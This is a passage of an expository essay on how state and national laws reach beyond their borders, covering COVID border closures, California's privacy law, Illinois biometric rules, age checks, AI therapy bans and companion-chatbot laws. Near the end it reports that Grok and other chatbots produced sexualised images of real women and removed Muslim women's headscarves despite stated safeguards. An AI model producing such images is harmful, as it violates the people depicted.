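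Justice Malcolm Rowe, who comes from the province, wrote separately that limited access by air and sea allowed Newfoundland to maintain a "cordon sanitaire", a guarded line around an uninfected area, which most of Canada could not have done. Joshua Shaw, a law professor quoted in National Magazine's *Supreme Court upholds Newfoundland and Labrador’s COVID-era restrictions*, takes Rowe to mean that other places may not be able to justify a similar ban. On that view, a province must be able to close its border effectively before it can justify keeping out people like Taylor.

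### Why most border closures did little

The evidence from national borders is much less encouraging. In *Did border closures slow SARS-CoV-2?*, Shiraef, Friesen and colleagues (2022) recorded more than 1,000 closures and analysed 185 countries and territories week by week from January 2020 to April 2021. They matched each country that closed its border with similar countries that did not close theirs that week, taking account of wealth, age, testing and domestic restrictions. They then compared how the growth in new cases changed over the next five weeks.

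Shiraef and colleagues used a compressed scale to keep extreme outbreaks from dominating the results. Two weeks after a strict domestic lockdown began, their measure of growth had fallen by 0.67 (interval 0.22 to 1.11). It had risen by 0.21 after a complete border closure and fallen by 0.04 after a partial one, but neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero. They had expected early closures to help islands, partly because some islands with strict controls fared better in the 1918–19 influenza pandemic, but found no effect there either.

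Most complete closures began in March 2020, when the virus was already in the countries closing their borders, and nearly all closures exempted groups such as citizens or workers. Some closures may have encouraged citizens to rush home. So the study is good evidence against closing a border late and with many exceptions.

It is weaker evidence against closing the border of a place with almost no infections. After the 24 strictest closures, growth fell by 0.45, but the interval runs from a fall of 1.13 to a rise of 0.21, so these closures may have had no effect or a larger effect than the lockdowns. The island test included only 47 complete closures. Five weeks is also a short time to judge a closure in a place like Newfoundland, where it might prevent an outbreak that would otherwise begin months later.

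Newfoundland could check travellers at a small number of entry points and quarantine those it let in. Ireland could do neither at its land border, and most countries that closed their borders could not fully do both. A government that can't check who or what is coming in, and can't rely on a company's geoblocking to do it, has to persuade its neighbours to act as well.

### Coordination between open borders

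Ruktanonchai, Floyd and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the impact of coordinated COVID-19 exit strategies across Europe*, examined what coordinating exits from COVID-19 restrictions might have achieved. They divided Europe into regions of 150,000 to 800,000 people, estimated travel between them from Google and Vodafone phone data, and simulated the epidemic over six months from April 2020.

In the first set of simulations, one country ended its lockdown on April 15 while the others kept theirs for at least four more weeks. When France ended its lockdown early, the virus infected a quarter of Europeans 35 days sooner than when every country ended lockdown together. Early exits by Germany, Italy and Poland also had large effects. Early exits by smaller or less connected countries made little difference, because in those runs the second epidemic came mainly from central Turkey, where the lockdown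 had reduced movement least.

They then simulated countries alternating between lockdown and normal life, either all at the same time or with only half in lockdown at any time. With four rounds of three-week lockdowns, synchronized lockdowns ended local transmission in 90% of runs, compared with 5% for unsynchronized ones. With four-week lockdowns, two synchronized rounds were enough, while countries that took turns needed four.

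In both versions with four three-week rounds, each country spent the same number of weeks in lockdown, so the benefit came entirely from timing. When countries took turns, travellers from the open half kept bringing the virus back to the half that had just suppressed it.

The 90% figure is optimistic because Ruktanonchai and colleagues left out travellers from other continents. They interpret it as the chance of getting cases low enough for testing and tracing to deal with new arrivals. They may also have overestimated the harm from poor coordination, because their simulated travellers did not reliably return home and long-distance travel had fallen by more than they assumed. In one scenario, with only two rounds of three weeks, the countries that took turns ended with fewer cases, but only because so many of their people had already caught the virus.

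*Local lockdowns outperform global lockdown* (Karatayev, Anand and Bauch, 2020) seems at first to support the opposite policy. It simulated Ontario after an initial 75-day closure and compared two policies. Schools and workplaces closed either across the province when its total confirmed cases passed a trigger, or in each county when that county's cases did. At the best trigger level, closing by county needed 22% fewer person-days of closure and kept infections within 1% of the lowest number that approach could achieve.

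The local approach did better because the virus often died out by chance in small counties, which then had no reason to stay closed. The local approach still did better when Karatayev and colleagues doubled travel between counties.

Much of that advantage disappeared when counties chose different triggers. Counties that reopened too early exported infections to their neighbours, which had to close again, so both infections and days of closure rose. Karatayev and colleagues also assumed that counties would close as soon as they reached their trigger. Real officials might hesitate, which would make the local approach less effective.

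The two simulations are compatible because they tested different lockdown rules. In the European one, governments locked down on set dates regardless of case numbers, so staggered lockdowns let the virus survive in places that were open. In the Ontario one, counties closed where the virus was spreading, and closing the rest would have prevented few infections. The counties could follow different schedules as long as they used the same trigger for closing, and Karatayev and colleagues conclude that the province should coordinate that trigger.

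## California's privacy law outside California

In the pandemic, governments had to persuade one another to adopt common rules. When California's privacy law took effect in 2020, many commentators expected companies to apply it nationwide without other states having to adopt it. A website serves the whole country from the same computers, so giving everyone California's rights seemed easier than sorting visitors by state.

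### What the law gives Californians

The California Consumer Privacy Act was the first broad privacy law in the United States. Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, had gathered enough signatures to put a stricter version on the ballot, and he withdrew it when legislators passed the act in 2018. Since January 1, 2020, Californians have been able to find out what personal information a company holds about them, make the company delete it, and forbid its sale.

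Voters strengthened the act in November 2020, and the changes took effect on January 1, 2023. Residents can now also correct their information, limit the use of sensitive details, and stop companies from "sharing" their data. Sharing means passing data on for advertising that follows people from site to site, even if no money changes hands. The amendment created a state privacy agency to enforce the rules.

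The act applies to for-profit companies that do business in California if they have annual revenue of at least $25 million, earn at least half their revenue from selling or sharing data, or buy, sell or share the data of at least 100,000 Californians or households.

The act lets a company collect and sell personal data until the person objects, whereas the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, requires a legal basis, such as consent, before a company collects the data. Covered websites usually have to show a link such as "Do Not Sell or Share My Personal Information". They also have to obey Global Privacy Control, a browser setting that sends an opt-out request to every site the user visits. Since January 2026, sites have had to confirm that they obeyed the signal, though Grigsby (2026) complains in *GPC Opt Out* that many cookie banners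 do this confusingly.

### A company's three options

A company that serves the whole country can respond to a state law in three ways, each with a different cost. Let N be its number of users, s the share of them who live in the state, c the yearly cost of compliance per user, F the fixed yearly cost of running a separate version, and m the yearly profit per user. The costs are:

- apply the rule to everyone: cN
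- run a separate version: F + csN
- leave the state: msN

For a privacy law, c is mostly the advertising income a company loses when people opt out. If one user in 20 opts out and the company loses $2 on each, c is $0.10 per user. Suppose the company has 100 million users and earns $5 a year from each. California has about 12% of the country's people, and West Virginia has about 0.5%.

| Share of users in the state | Fixed cost of a separate version | Apply to everyone | Separate version | Leave | Cheapest option |
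|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | $8 million | $10 million | $9.2 million | $60 million | Separate version |
| 12% | $12 million | $10 million | $13.2 million | $60 million | Apply to everyone |
| 0.5% | $8 million | $10 million | $8.05 million | $2.5 million | Leave |
| 0.5% | $12 million | $10 million | $12.05 million | $2.5 million | Leave |

Applying the rule to everyone costs less than keeping a separate version when F, the added cost of the separate version, is greater than cN(1 − s), the cost of protecting people outside the state. For California, the cost of protecting people outside the state is $8.8 million, so a fairly small change in F can decide whether people in the other 49 states get any protection.

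What the company in the example does also depends on the state's size. When F is $8 million, it leaves a state with less than about 1.6% of its users, builds a separate version for a state with between 1.6% and 20%, and applies the state's rule to all its users if the state has more than 20%. When F is $12 million, a separate version is never the cheapest option, so the company leaves a state with less than 2% of its users and applies a larger state's rule to everyone. A small state like West Virginia could therefore copy California's law word for word and end up with fewer services instead of more privacy.

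*Cost-Based California Effects* (Frankenreiter, 2022) points out that small companies should be more willing than large ones to extend a rule to all their users. For a company with 10 million users and the same cost per user, applying the rule to everyone costs $1 million, while a separate version still costs at least $8 million.

A company is also more likely to extend a right that few people use. Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests* (2026) reports that close to 150 of the roughly 570 data brokers registered in California, which trade in personal information, had received no deletion requests from Californians. Offering that right to the whole country would cost such a firm almost nothing. But if half of all users opted out, c in the example would rise to $1, and applying the rule to everyone would cost $100 million, compared with $24 million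 for a separate version with F at $12 million. Opt-outs could soon become more common, because California will require browsers to include an opt-out setting from 2027.

The formula leaves out other reasons for extending a rule, such as looking trustworthy or attracting customers who care about privacy. Frankenreiter argues that the reason matters to people outside the state. Customers probably gain if a company extends a protection because they want it, but if it does so only to avoid running two versions, they may pay higher prices for something they would not have chosen.

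### Who extended the rights

In 2019, Microsoft promised to extend the act's core rights to all its customers in the United States. It had already done most of the work in 2018, when it extended the main GDPR rights to customers worldwide, and it said many of them would find those controls stronger than California's. It also relied much less on advertising than Google or Facebook did. Its promise shows that some companies will apply a state's rules outside that state, but Microsoft was one of the companies for which doing so cost the least.

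Tran, Mehrotra and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Compliance with the California Consumer Privacy Act Over Space and Time*, tested how often websites showed California's opt-out link to visitors in other states. They visited 1,016 popular websites twice a month from January to July 2023, using connections that made them appear to be in California, Virginia, Colorado, Utah or Illinois. Virginia's privacy law was already in force, Colorado's took effect in July 2023, and Utah's at the end of the year. Illinois had no comparable law, so a company that showed the link there probably wasn't following a local rule.

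Of the 581 sites that showed the link in at least one state, 453 (78%) showed it in all five. Another 108 showed it only in some or all of the four states that had passed privacy laws. Of these, 55 showed it only in California and Virginia, and nine showed it only in California. The number of sites with a link in Colorado rose sharply just before its law took effect. Some companies were therefore running separate versions for different states and adding the link in a state only when they had to.

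A company that shows an opt-out link may still refuse the request. A visitor in Illinois could click "Your Privacy Choices" on Walmart's site, but after choosing Illinois as their state of residence, they saw the message "additional requests are not available in your state of residence". Lumen, a telecommunications company, let Californians opt out of the sale and sharing of their data, while Virginians could opt out of sale and targeted advertising. Tran and colleagues counted links but did not test how many worked for people outside California, because that would have meant completing the whole process on each site.

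The leakage rate depends heavily on how many links work for outsiders, because about seven Americans live outside California for every one inside. If 78% of the links worked for outsiders, and outsiders used them as often as Californians did, the law would stop about 5.7 unwanted sales of data elsewhere for every one it stopped in California, a leakage rate of −5.7. If only one in ten of those links worked, the rate would be about −0.6, and outsiders would still benefit more than half as much as Californians.

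The answer also matters for federal policy. In 2022, a House committee voted 53 to 2 for a national privacy bill that would have displaced parts of California's law. Nancy Pelosi, then the Speaker and a Californian, blocked it. Tran and colleagues describe their study as a first step towards judging her decision. Other Americans lost little when the bill died if companies already give everyone California's rights. Otherwise, Pelosi may have protected Californians but left other Americans worse off. The 78% figure supports her decision only to the extent that the links work.

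### Whether opting out works in California

The links do not always work for Californians either. In *Dark Patterns in the Opt-Out Process* (Tran, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2024), the same research group posed as a fictional Californian and tried to opt out on 330 websites that the act probably covers. Nearly 30% of the requests failed, could not be sent, or had an unclear result. Most of the sites used at least one "dark pattern", a design that steers people away from the choice they want.

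Browser signals should be easier to use, since nobody has to fill in a form. A site that receives a signal is supposed to record the opt-out in a short code that advertising companies can read. *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time* (Hausladen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) checked these codes on sites that showed signs of selling or sharing data. Of the sites with such codes, 44% recorded the opt-out in every code in December 2023 and 45% did in April 2024.

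For *One String to Rule Them All* (2026), Aziz and Wilson visited 7,896 popular sites from internet addresses in California between August and November 2025. About 47% of the sites that used the industry's codes recorded the opt-out. For the newer of two coding systems, that was a large improvement on the 15% that Hausladen and colleagues found in April 2024, although the two samples of sites differed.

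Recording an opt-out does little if advertisers never learn of it. Aziz and Wilson found that 82.7% of the advertisers in their data never received either code, even on sites that used them. Some of those advertisers may have received the information in another form, or may have had contracts that let them handle data only on the site's behalf, which the act allows. Tracking fell slightly after an opt-out. Between 57 and 64% of sites loaded fewer tracking pixels, the invisible images that report a visit to an advertiser, but only 5 to 7% stopped loading them.

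Their data also contain some evidence of national reach. The newer code lets a site fill in a section for California, for other states or for the whole United States. Of the sites that used it, 490 filled in only the national section and 232 filled in only the California one. The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the companies that filled in only the national section apparently found it easier to treat the country as one place. This doesn't show that they obey an opt-out from someone in Illinois.

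Privacy policies spread more easily than changes in tracking. *PrivAudit* (Dawoud, Krishnamurthy and Aggarwal, 2026) examined 602 websites that the act covers and 396 that it does not. Of the uncovered sites, 43% mentioned the act in their policies, and 57% described a way to opt out, compared with 77% of covered sites. A small company may have copied a larger one's policy or used a standard template, which costs almost nothing.

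On covered sites, the browser signal reduced tracking cookies, the small files that let advertisers recognise a visitor, by 55%. But 39% of the covered sites that claimed to obey the signal set as many tracking cookies as before. Dawoud and colleagues say this is a reason to investigate a site but does not prove that it broke the law, because the act regulates the sale and sharing of data and does not ban cookies.

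The privacy firm webXray reached a harsher conclusion in an audit of California web traffic in March 2026. The Record reports that the audit found 194 advertising services that ignored opt-out signals, and that Google ignored them 86% of the time. The Markup (2026) lists Microsoft among the companies the audit accuses, seven years after the company's promise to the whole country. However, Pixel Envy's *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured* notes that webXray markets its product to lawyers who bring privacy cases, and Google, Meta and Microsoft dispute its findings. The academic studies are better evidence, and they also found that opt-outs often fail.

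The researchers ran all of these tests of the browser signal from California. Companies have less reason to obey the signal from a visitor in a state that doesn't require it, so the failure rate is probably higher there. The California results are therefore a rough upper limit on what other Americans gain.

### What Europe's rules did elsewhere

The GDPR is a second test of whether a strict privacy law affects people outside its jurisdiction. It protects people in the European Union, but American companies with European customers had to decide whether to give Americans the same protection. In 2018, Google and Facebook announced changes for users everywhere, and commentators took these changes as typical.

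Frankenreiter found that American websites often gave Europeans privacy protections that they did not give Americans. He collected weekly copies of the privacy policies of 693 websites from late 2017 to October 2019, and checked a random sample of 150 American ones against nine of the GDPR's requirements. By October 2018, 52 of the 150 met more than half of the requirements for their European customers, but only ten did so for Americans. In April 2018, Airbnb's American policy let any user ask the company to erase personal information, but from January 2019 it offered full deletion only "in certain jurisdictions".

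This suggests that a separate version of a privacy policy is cheap and that companies often choose it. For the same reason, Frankenreiter doubts that California's law will become national, although he notes that companies may find it easier to identify a visitor's country than their state. An American company can usually tell that a visitor to its website is in France, but it may have more trouble placing a Nevadan who lives near the California line.

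In *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (2022), Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues studied what websites did instead of what they promised, and found a much larger effect outside Europe. They followed more than 110,000 websites for a year before the GDPR took effect in May 2018 and for six months after. When a page loads, it may contact outside firms that supply advertising, visitor statistics or other services. After the GDPR took effect, websites contacted these firms much less often, especially where the contact involved personal data, and the fall was larger on less popular sites. Sites that the GDPR did not bind also cut back.

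The two studies are compatible if treating visitors differently by location costs more for a site's code than for its legal text. A lawyer can limit a right to Europeans by adding one sentence. A site that removes an advertising firm's code from its pages usually removes it for every visitor, unless an engineer builds a second version. In the formula, F is close to zero for the text and higher for the code. If this is right, a state privacy law will do more for people outside the state when it changes how a site works than when it gives people a right to make requests.

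Like neighbouring counties in the pandemic studies, the websites outside Europe were not a clean comparison group. They may also have changed for another reason, such as the March 2018 scandal over the political firm Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data. The timing fits the GDPR, but six months is too short to show whether the fall lasted.

The spillover also hurt some firms outside Europe. An earlier version of the study, *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data* by Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues, reports that the market for web technology became more concentrated and that Google lost less business than its smaller rivals, some of which were outside Europe.

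### How other states copied the law

California's law also spread because other legislatures wrote similar ones. Virginia and Colorado passed privacy laws in 2021, Connecticut and Utah in 2022, and Aziz and Wilson count 18 states besides California with online privacy laws. Chander, Kaminski and McGeveran (2019), in *Catalyzing Privacy Law*, argue that California, more than the European Union, prompted this wave. Europe's strict privacy rules had existed for over two decades without inspiring a broad American law. They credit individual "norm entrepreneurs", connected people who promote a new standard until others adopt it. Mactaggart, who held no public office when he began his campaign, fits this definition.

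Copying differs from de facto national reach because a legislature that copies a law can change it, and its own voters can object. Many states did change California's law. Virginia, Colorado and Utah require companies to let people opt out but do not prescribe the wording of a link, and Tran and colleagues describe the laws in Virginia and Utah as much weaker than California's. *Privacy, Practice, and Performance*, an article in the *California Law Review*, counts more than fifty American proposals for broad privacy laws in three years, most of which combined individual rights with internal compliance duties. The article disputes the common view that such proposals are groundbreaking, so the number of laws alone isn't a good measure of how much privacy people gained.

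Copying can also give a company reason to extend the protection to states that have no law. In the example with F at $8 million, a separate version for California was slightly cheaper than a national one. If more states adopt the same rule until it covers 35% of the company's users, the separate version costs $8 million plus $3.5 million, or $11.5 million, while the national version still costs $10 million. The company switches to the national version, and the remaining states get the protection without legislating. If the states' laws differ, the company must build several versions, which raises F and has the same effect. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Navigating Global Privacy Control’s Not-So-Simple Implementation* counted ten states that would require websites to honour browser opt-out signals before the end of 2025, so a national version may already be cheaper for some companies.

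Privacy laws in other states make the influence of California's law harder to measure. A visitor in Colorado may see an opt-out link today because of California's law or because of Colorado's own, and counting links cannot separate the two. The best remaining test is in states such as Illinois that still have no broad privacy law, and there are fewer of them each year.

### Illinois and face recognition

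Illinois does have an older, narrower privacy law with much larger penalties. The Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get consent before collecting data such as fingerprints or face scans. Residents can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, without showing that they lost money. A company that scans a million residents' faces without consent therefore risks at least $1 billion in damages.

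Californians can sue under their state's privacy act only over certain data breaches, and officials enforce the rest. The Record reports fines of $1.2 million for the cosmetics retailer Sephora in 2022 and $2.75 million for Disney in February 2026. By comparison, Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle a single case in Illinois over software that suggested names for people in photographs.

Several companies responded by withholding products or features. In 2018, Google's Arts & Culture app matched users' selfies with museum portraits, but not in Illinois. Sony did not sell its robot dog Aibo there, because the dog recognises its owner's face. Google's Nest cameras can learn to recognise familiar visitors, but Google disabled that feature in Illinois.

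In the earlier example, a company left a state only if it had less than about 2% of the company's users. Illinois has almost 4% of the country's people, but these companies gave up only one product or feature there and kept the customers. If a face-matching feature earns $0.10 a year per user, a company with 100 million users loses less than $400,000 a year by switching it off in Illinois. A single lawsuit could cost far more. People in Illinois were spared the scans, but some also lost products they would gladly have consented to use.

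Facebook went further in November 2021, about eight months after a judge approved the $650 million settlement. It announced that it would shut down its face recognition system for all users and delete the face templates of more than a billion people. If the Illinois law caused this, it affected about 80 times as many people as live in Illinois, which has under 13 million.

The law was probably one cause among several. Facebook cited public concern about the technology and the lack of clear rules from regulators. It also faced legal risk elsewhere, and in 2024 its parent company, Meta, agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion over similar claims. A company that expects lawsuits in many places has a reason to drop a feature everywhere, an option that the three-way choice leaves out. Companies can also reverse such decisions, as Meta did in part in 2024, when it began using face recognition again to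 detect fraudulent advertisements that used celebrities' faces.

The settlement with Clearview AI had a more durable effect outside Illinois because it was legally binding. Clearview, a New York company, had copied billions of photographs from the internet and sold police a tool that searched them for matching faces. This harmed Illinois residents from outside the state, because Clearview could scan their photographs even if nobody there used the service. The American Civil Liberties Union sued in 2020. Under the settlement of May 2022, Clearview may not give most private companies access to its database anywhere in the United States. It also agreed not to sell access to police or other public bodies in Illinois for five years, and to let Illinois residents ask it to block their faces from search results.

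The ban on private customers protects people in every state, but the ban on police use protects only people in Illinois and ends in 2027. Police in Indiana can still use Clearview to search for an Illinois resident unless she has asked the company to block her face.

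## State limits on adult sites, chatbots, undressing tools and election deepfakes

Google and Sony kept products out of Illinois to avoid lawsuits under a law that regulated face scans but did not ban the products. Other state laws are meant to keep a service, or a kind of content, away from residents. When such a ban covers a website with no premises in the state, the website's owner usually has to work out which visitors are in the state and turn them away.

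### How a website guesses a visitor's state

Geoblocking usually starts with the visitor's IP address, the number that tells other computers where to send data. Specialist companies sell databases that match each IP address with a probable country, state and city. The website looks up the visitor's address and, if the database places it in a blocked state, shows a notice instead of the service. A company with paying customers can also check their billing addresses, and an app can ask for the phone's location.

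An IP address belongs to a connection, which may be in a different place from the person using it. A mobile carrier may route a whole region's traffic through one city, so a phone in southern Illinois can appear to be in Missouri. Many people also use a virtual private network (VPN), which replaces their address with that of a computer elsewhere. The databases that match addresses to places are usually right about the country but less reliable about the state.

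Even a small error rate can affect many outsiders, because they greatly outnumber the residents of any one state. Suppose a service has 10 million American users, 400,000 of them in Illinois. If the database places 5% of the Illinois users elsewhere and 1% of the other users in Illinois, the block misses 20,000 Illinois users and wrongly stops 96,000 users outside the state, who make up about one in five of those blocked.

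A company could avoid these errors by applying a state's rule to everyone, but adult sites rarely do. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026), a study of European age checks, examined 154 sites and found only two that checked ages regardless of where the visitor appeared to be.

### Age checks for adult sites

Since January 1, 2023, Louisiana has required a website to verify that visitors are adults if more than a third of its content is sexual material harmful to minors. The US Supreme Court upheld Texas's age-check law by six votes to three in June 2025. By January 2026, 25 states had age-check laws in force, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026). The one-third threshold leaves out sites with a smaller share of such material, including Reddit, according to *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026).

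The two largest adult sites in the United States responded differently to state age-check laws. Pornhub complied in Louisiana, where visitors could prove they were over 18 without revealing much else about themselves. Most later laws required more intrusive checks, and Pornhub blocked visitors from nearly every state that passed one. By February 2026 it was blocking 23 states. In Florida, it warned users 12 days ahead, according to the digital rights group EFF, and cut off access on January 1, 2025. XVideos, which operates from the Czech Republic, kept serving all these states without checking ages.

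Pornhub left Texas and Florida, even though they have about 16% of the US population between them. In Louisiana, where it complied with the age-check law, its traffic had fallen by 80%, according to the trade publication Biometric Update. A company that loses that many visitors by complying loses little more by leaving, and it has good reason not to extend age checks to other states.

This split let researchers see where users went. Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, used Google Trends, which reports how often people in each state search for a term on a scale where the term's busiest week is 100. They compared each state that adopted a law with a "synthetic control", a blend of states without one. For example, if a blend of 60% of one state and 40% of another had closely matched Louisiana's searches during 2022, any gap after the law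 began would be the estimated effect. To combine states whose laws began on different dates, they used a related method that estimates the patterns the states have in common.

They registered their hypotheses and main method in advance and repeated the analysis with other reasonable methodological choices, such as a different starting year. The direction of the results held across 3,200 estimates. The journal version, *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (2026), reports the same percentages.

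| Search term | Average change over the first 12 weeks (points) | Change over three months |
|---|---|---|
| Pornhub, which complied or withdrew | −33.8 | −51% |
| XVideos, which ignored the laws | +27.9 | +48.1% |
| "VPN" | +13.3 | +23.6% |
| "porn" | +3.5 | +4.3% |

Subtracting the 48% rise in searches for XVideos from the 51% fall in searches for Pornhub doesn't give the laws' net effect, because each percentage is relative to that site's own earlier searches. If XVideos had half as many searches as Pornhub before a law, it gained about 24 for every 51 that Pornhub lost. If the two had started level, it gained 48. Smaller sites, which together receive most of the visits, may have gained too. Lang and colleagues think total consumption probably fell, but search data can't show by how much.

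Searches closely tracked estimated visits to Pornhub (a correlation of 0.84) and XVideos (0.81), but Google doesn't report searchers' ages. The data therefore can't show whether minors, whom the laws are meant to protect, changed their behaviour more or less than adults did. A search for "VPN" also doesn't show whether the person installed one, or why. In a separate study, George Ford of the Phoenix Center, a Washington think tank, found that the rise in VPN searches lasted about 20 weeks, while a rise in searches for "free porn" showed no sign of fading. Interest in VPNs may have faded because people gave up, or because those who wanted one already had it.

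Almost none of this is leakage in the sense of harm to other states. A teenager in Texas who switches from Pornhub to XVideos is still in Texas, so the leakage rate does not count the switch. When restaurants closed in 2020, customers likewise mostly went to grocery stores instead of crossing the state line. Some users may end up worse off if the new site is less careful about what it hosts. Many adults in the regulated state also lose a legal service or have to show identification to use it.

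### AI therapy in Illinois

Illinois went further than an age check and barred AI from conducting therapy. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which took effect in August 2025, forbids anyone to provide, advertise or offer therapy "to the public in this State" unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but not to hold therapeutic conversations with clients, detect their emotions or make treatment decisions. The fine is up to $10,000 per violation. The act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy.

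*Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), from the state's professional regulator, IDFPR, presents the act as protection from unqualified AI products. According to AEI, a conservative think tank, the governor also wanted to protect the jobs of the state's licensed therapists. The two aims can conflict, since banning a safe and useful chatbot would protect therapists' jobs without making patients safer.

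Ash, an app that marketed itself as the first AI designed for therapy, blocked new users in Illinois within days. According to Axios' *Illinois blocks AI from being your therapist* (2025), a pop-up told them that the state was still working out its policy. By October, Ash was using the message to urge them to email their legislators.

Earkick, whose chatbot appears as a cartoon panda, stayed and changed its wording, according to Shastri (2025) in *People are talking to this AI startup’s cartoon panda*. The company at first avoided calling the panda a therapist, then adopted the word because users were searching for it. In late September 2025 it changed the panda's description from "empathetic AI counselor" to "chatbot for self care". The new description was on a public website, so people in every state could see it, but Shastri reports no change in how the panda talks to them.

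The relabelling may still do some good, because a person who no longer sees the word "licensed" may look for a human therapist, or at least trust the chatbot less. Jared Moore, a Stanford researcher who has studied AI in therapy, told the Daily Herald that the marketing of these tools was plainly deceptive and that nobody should find a "licensed" therapy bot in an app store.

General chatbots such as ChatGPT mostly operated as before. Many of the state laws do not cover them because companies do not market them as therapy, though an unknown number of people use them for it. Ash's maker complained that the Illinois law had banned apps like Ash and left those chatbots "free to cause harm". The complaint is self-interested but partly fair. If most people in Illinois who would have used Ash turned to a general chatbot instead, the ban moved them from a product built for distressed people to one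 that was not. Nobody seems to have measured where they went.

There is also little evidence that the products Illinois banned were good. In a randomized trial that Shastri describes, users of Therabot, a chatbot built at Dartmouth College, had meaningfully fewer symptoms after eight weeks than people who did not use it. But a person monitored every conversation and stepped in when a reply was harmful, a safeguard that an ordinary commercial app is unlikely to have. Nicholas Jacobson, whose laboratory ran the trial, said the field needed more caution, but he objected that Illinois had given careful developers no clear way to prove that an app was safe and effective.

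The law's reach is also uncertain. It covers services meant to "improve" mental health, which Will Rinehart of AEI told CNN could include apps for meditation or journaling. But Axios reported that the law does not ban wellness apps such as Calm. The regulator told CNN that it would review complaints case by case. A small developer outside Illinois has to guess whether the law covers its app and whether anyone will complain, and may find it cheaper to leave the Illinois market.

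*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont besides Illinois. Utah allows such chatbots if they disclose that they are AI and protect users' data, so the same product can be legal there and illegal in Illinois (Quartz, 2026). The seven states have about a tenth of the country's people, so a therapy app can block users in all of them and keep most of its market. A California bill would also bar AI from practising psychotherapy (Ibarra, 2026, *As AI 'Therapists' Dish Out Advice*). If it became law, it would more than double the population living under a ban.

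### Companion chatbots in California and New York

California's companion-chatbot law, in force since January 2026, regulates how chatbots behave but lets any company offer one. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is AI to users who might otherwise think they are talking to a human. They must also have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and every three hours they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. *State laws on AI therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026) lists twelve companion-chatbot laws in eleven states as of October 2026, all requiring AI disclosure and crisis referrals. Moen, who works for an app maker, counted only laws whose official text he could read, so the true number may be higher.

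A company has good reason to apply such rules nationwide. Showing a crisis message to one more user costs almost nothing, and withholding it from a suicidal teenager in Ohio because Ohio has no such law would be hard to defend in court or the press.

It is much harder to establish whether the California law caused any national change. In late October 2025, about two weeks after California's governor signed the law, Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, announced that it would end open-ended chats for minors in every state. But the law did not require the company to go that far. Character.AI was also facing lawsuits from bereaved parents, and in September the Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into it and six other chatbot companies. It might have made the same decision without the California law.

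Attribution will become even harder as other states act. New York enacted a stricter law on October 28, 2026 (Levy 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). From January 1, it will ban a dozen "unsafe" features in companion chatbots' conversations with children, including claims that the chatbot has emotions or a real relationship with the child. It also bans messages that use flattery or encourage secrecy. In September, California passed a law requiring chatbot developers to assess their products' risks to children and submit to an independent audit.

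The two approaches should spread differently. An audit examines the product itself, so if the company then fixes a design flaw, it probably does so for children everywhere. New York's prohibitions apply to particular conversations, so a company could in principle have one chatbot for children in New York and another for children in New Jersey. But it would need to know each user's state as well as age, and the attorney general could sue if it got either wrong. The penalties include shutting down the chatbot and destroying data, which would be difficult to confine to one state. Many companies may decide that a single version for all children is safer.

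Vague wording could reduce that effect. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, told Levy that several of New York's categories are broad or undefined, which leaves it unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. A company that can't tell what the rule requires may respond narrowly, or bar minors as Character.AI did. If the ban applied nationwide, children in other states would lose the product because of New York's rule.

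States can also act without a chatbot law. Eight of them sued OpenAI in October 2026 under ordinary consumer protection law, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults. A settlement could bind the company nationwide, as some terms of Clearview's settlement in Illinois did.

### Where Grok may undress people

Undressing tools turn an ordinary photograph into a sexual image, usually of someone other than the user. Blocking users by location therefore protects a state's residents only from users in that state.

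X, Elon Musk's social network, announced such a block in January 2026, after users had been asking Grok, the chatbot made by his AI company xAI, to undress women and children in photographs. DW reported that X would stop the Grok account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for all users worldwide. X would also prevent people from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear, but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". The United Kingdom was one of them, according to TechSpot. The statement left X to decide where the images were illegal.

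The safeguards did not work well at first. The day after the announcement, The Washington Times (2026) found that free users could still edit images with Grok, though X had said only paying subscribers could. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that Grok was still hosting explicit material. The report drew on a WIRED investigation, also summarised in InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026), that found dozens of sexualised images and videos, some photorealistic. One target was the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Some of the material disappeared after WIRED asked about it. Canada's privacy commissioner said in preliminary findings that he had not yet seen evidence that the new limits worked.

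By October, xAI's Grok was one of several chatbots that refused some requests to remove a woman's dress but did remove Muslim women's headscarves in tests by The Guardian, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026). These reports show that Grok's safeguards were unreliable overall, but none compared a user in a country with a ban to one in a country without, so they don't show whether the location-based safeguards worked.

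Even a perfect geographic block would protect only some victims. Suppose people make 100 such images of a state's residents each year, 70 of them at the request of someone in the same state, such as a classmate or former partner. A block in that state would prevent those 70 but not the 30 requested elsewhere. It would also stop local users from targeting people in other states, even states that haven't passed a law. The local share may be high for private individuals, whose abusers often know them. It is probably tiny for a celebrity or a member of Congress, so only a limit on the tool itself, wherever its users are, would help them much.

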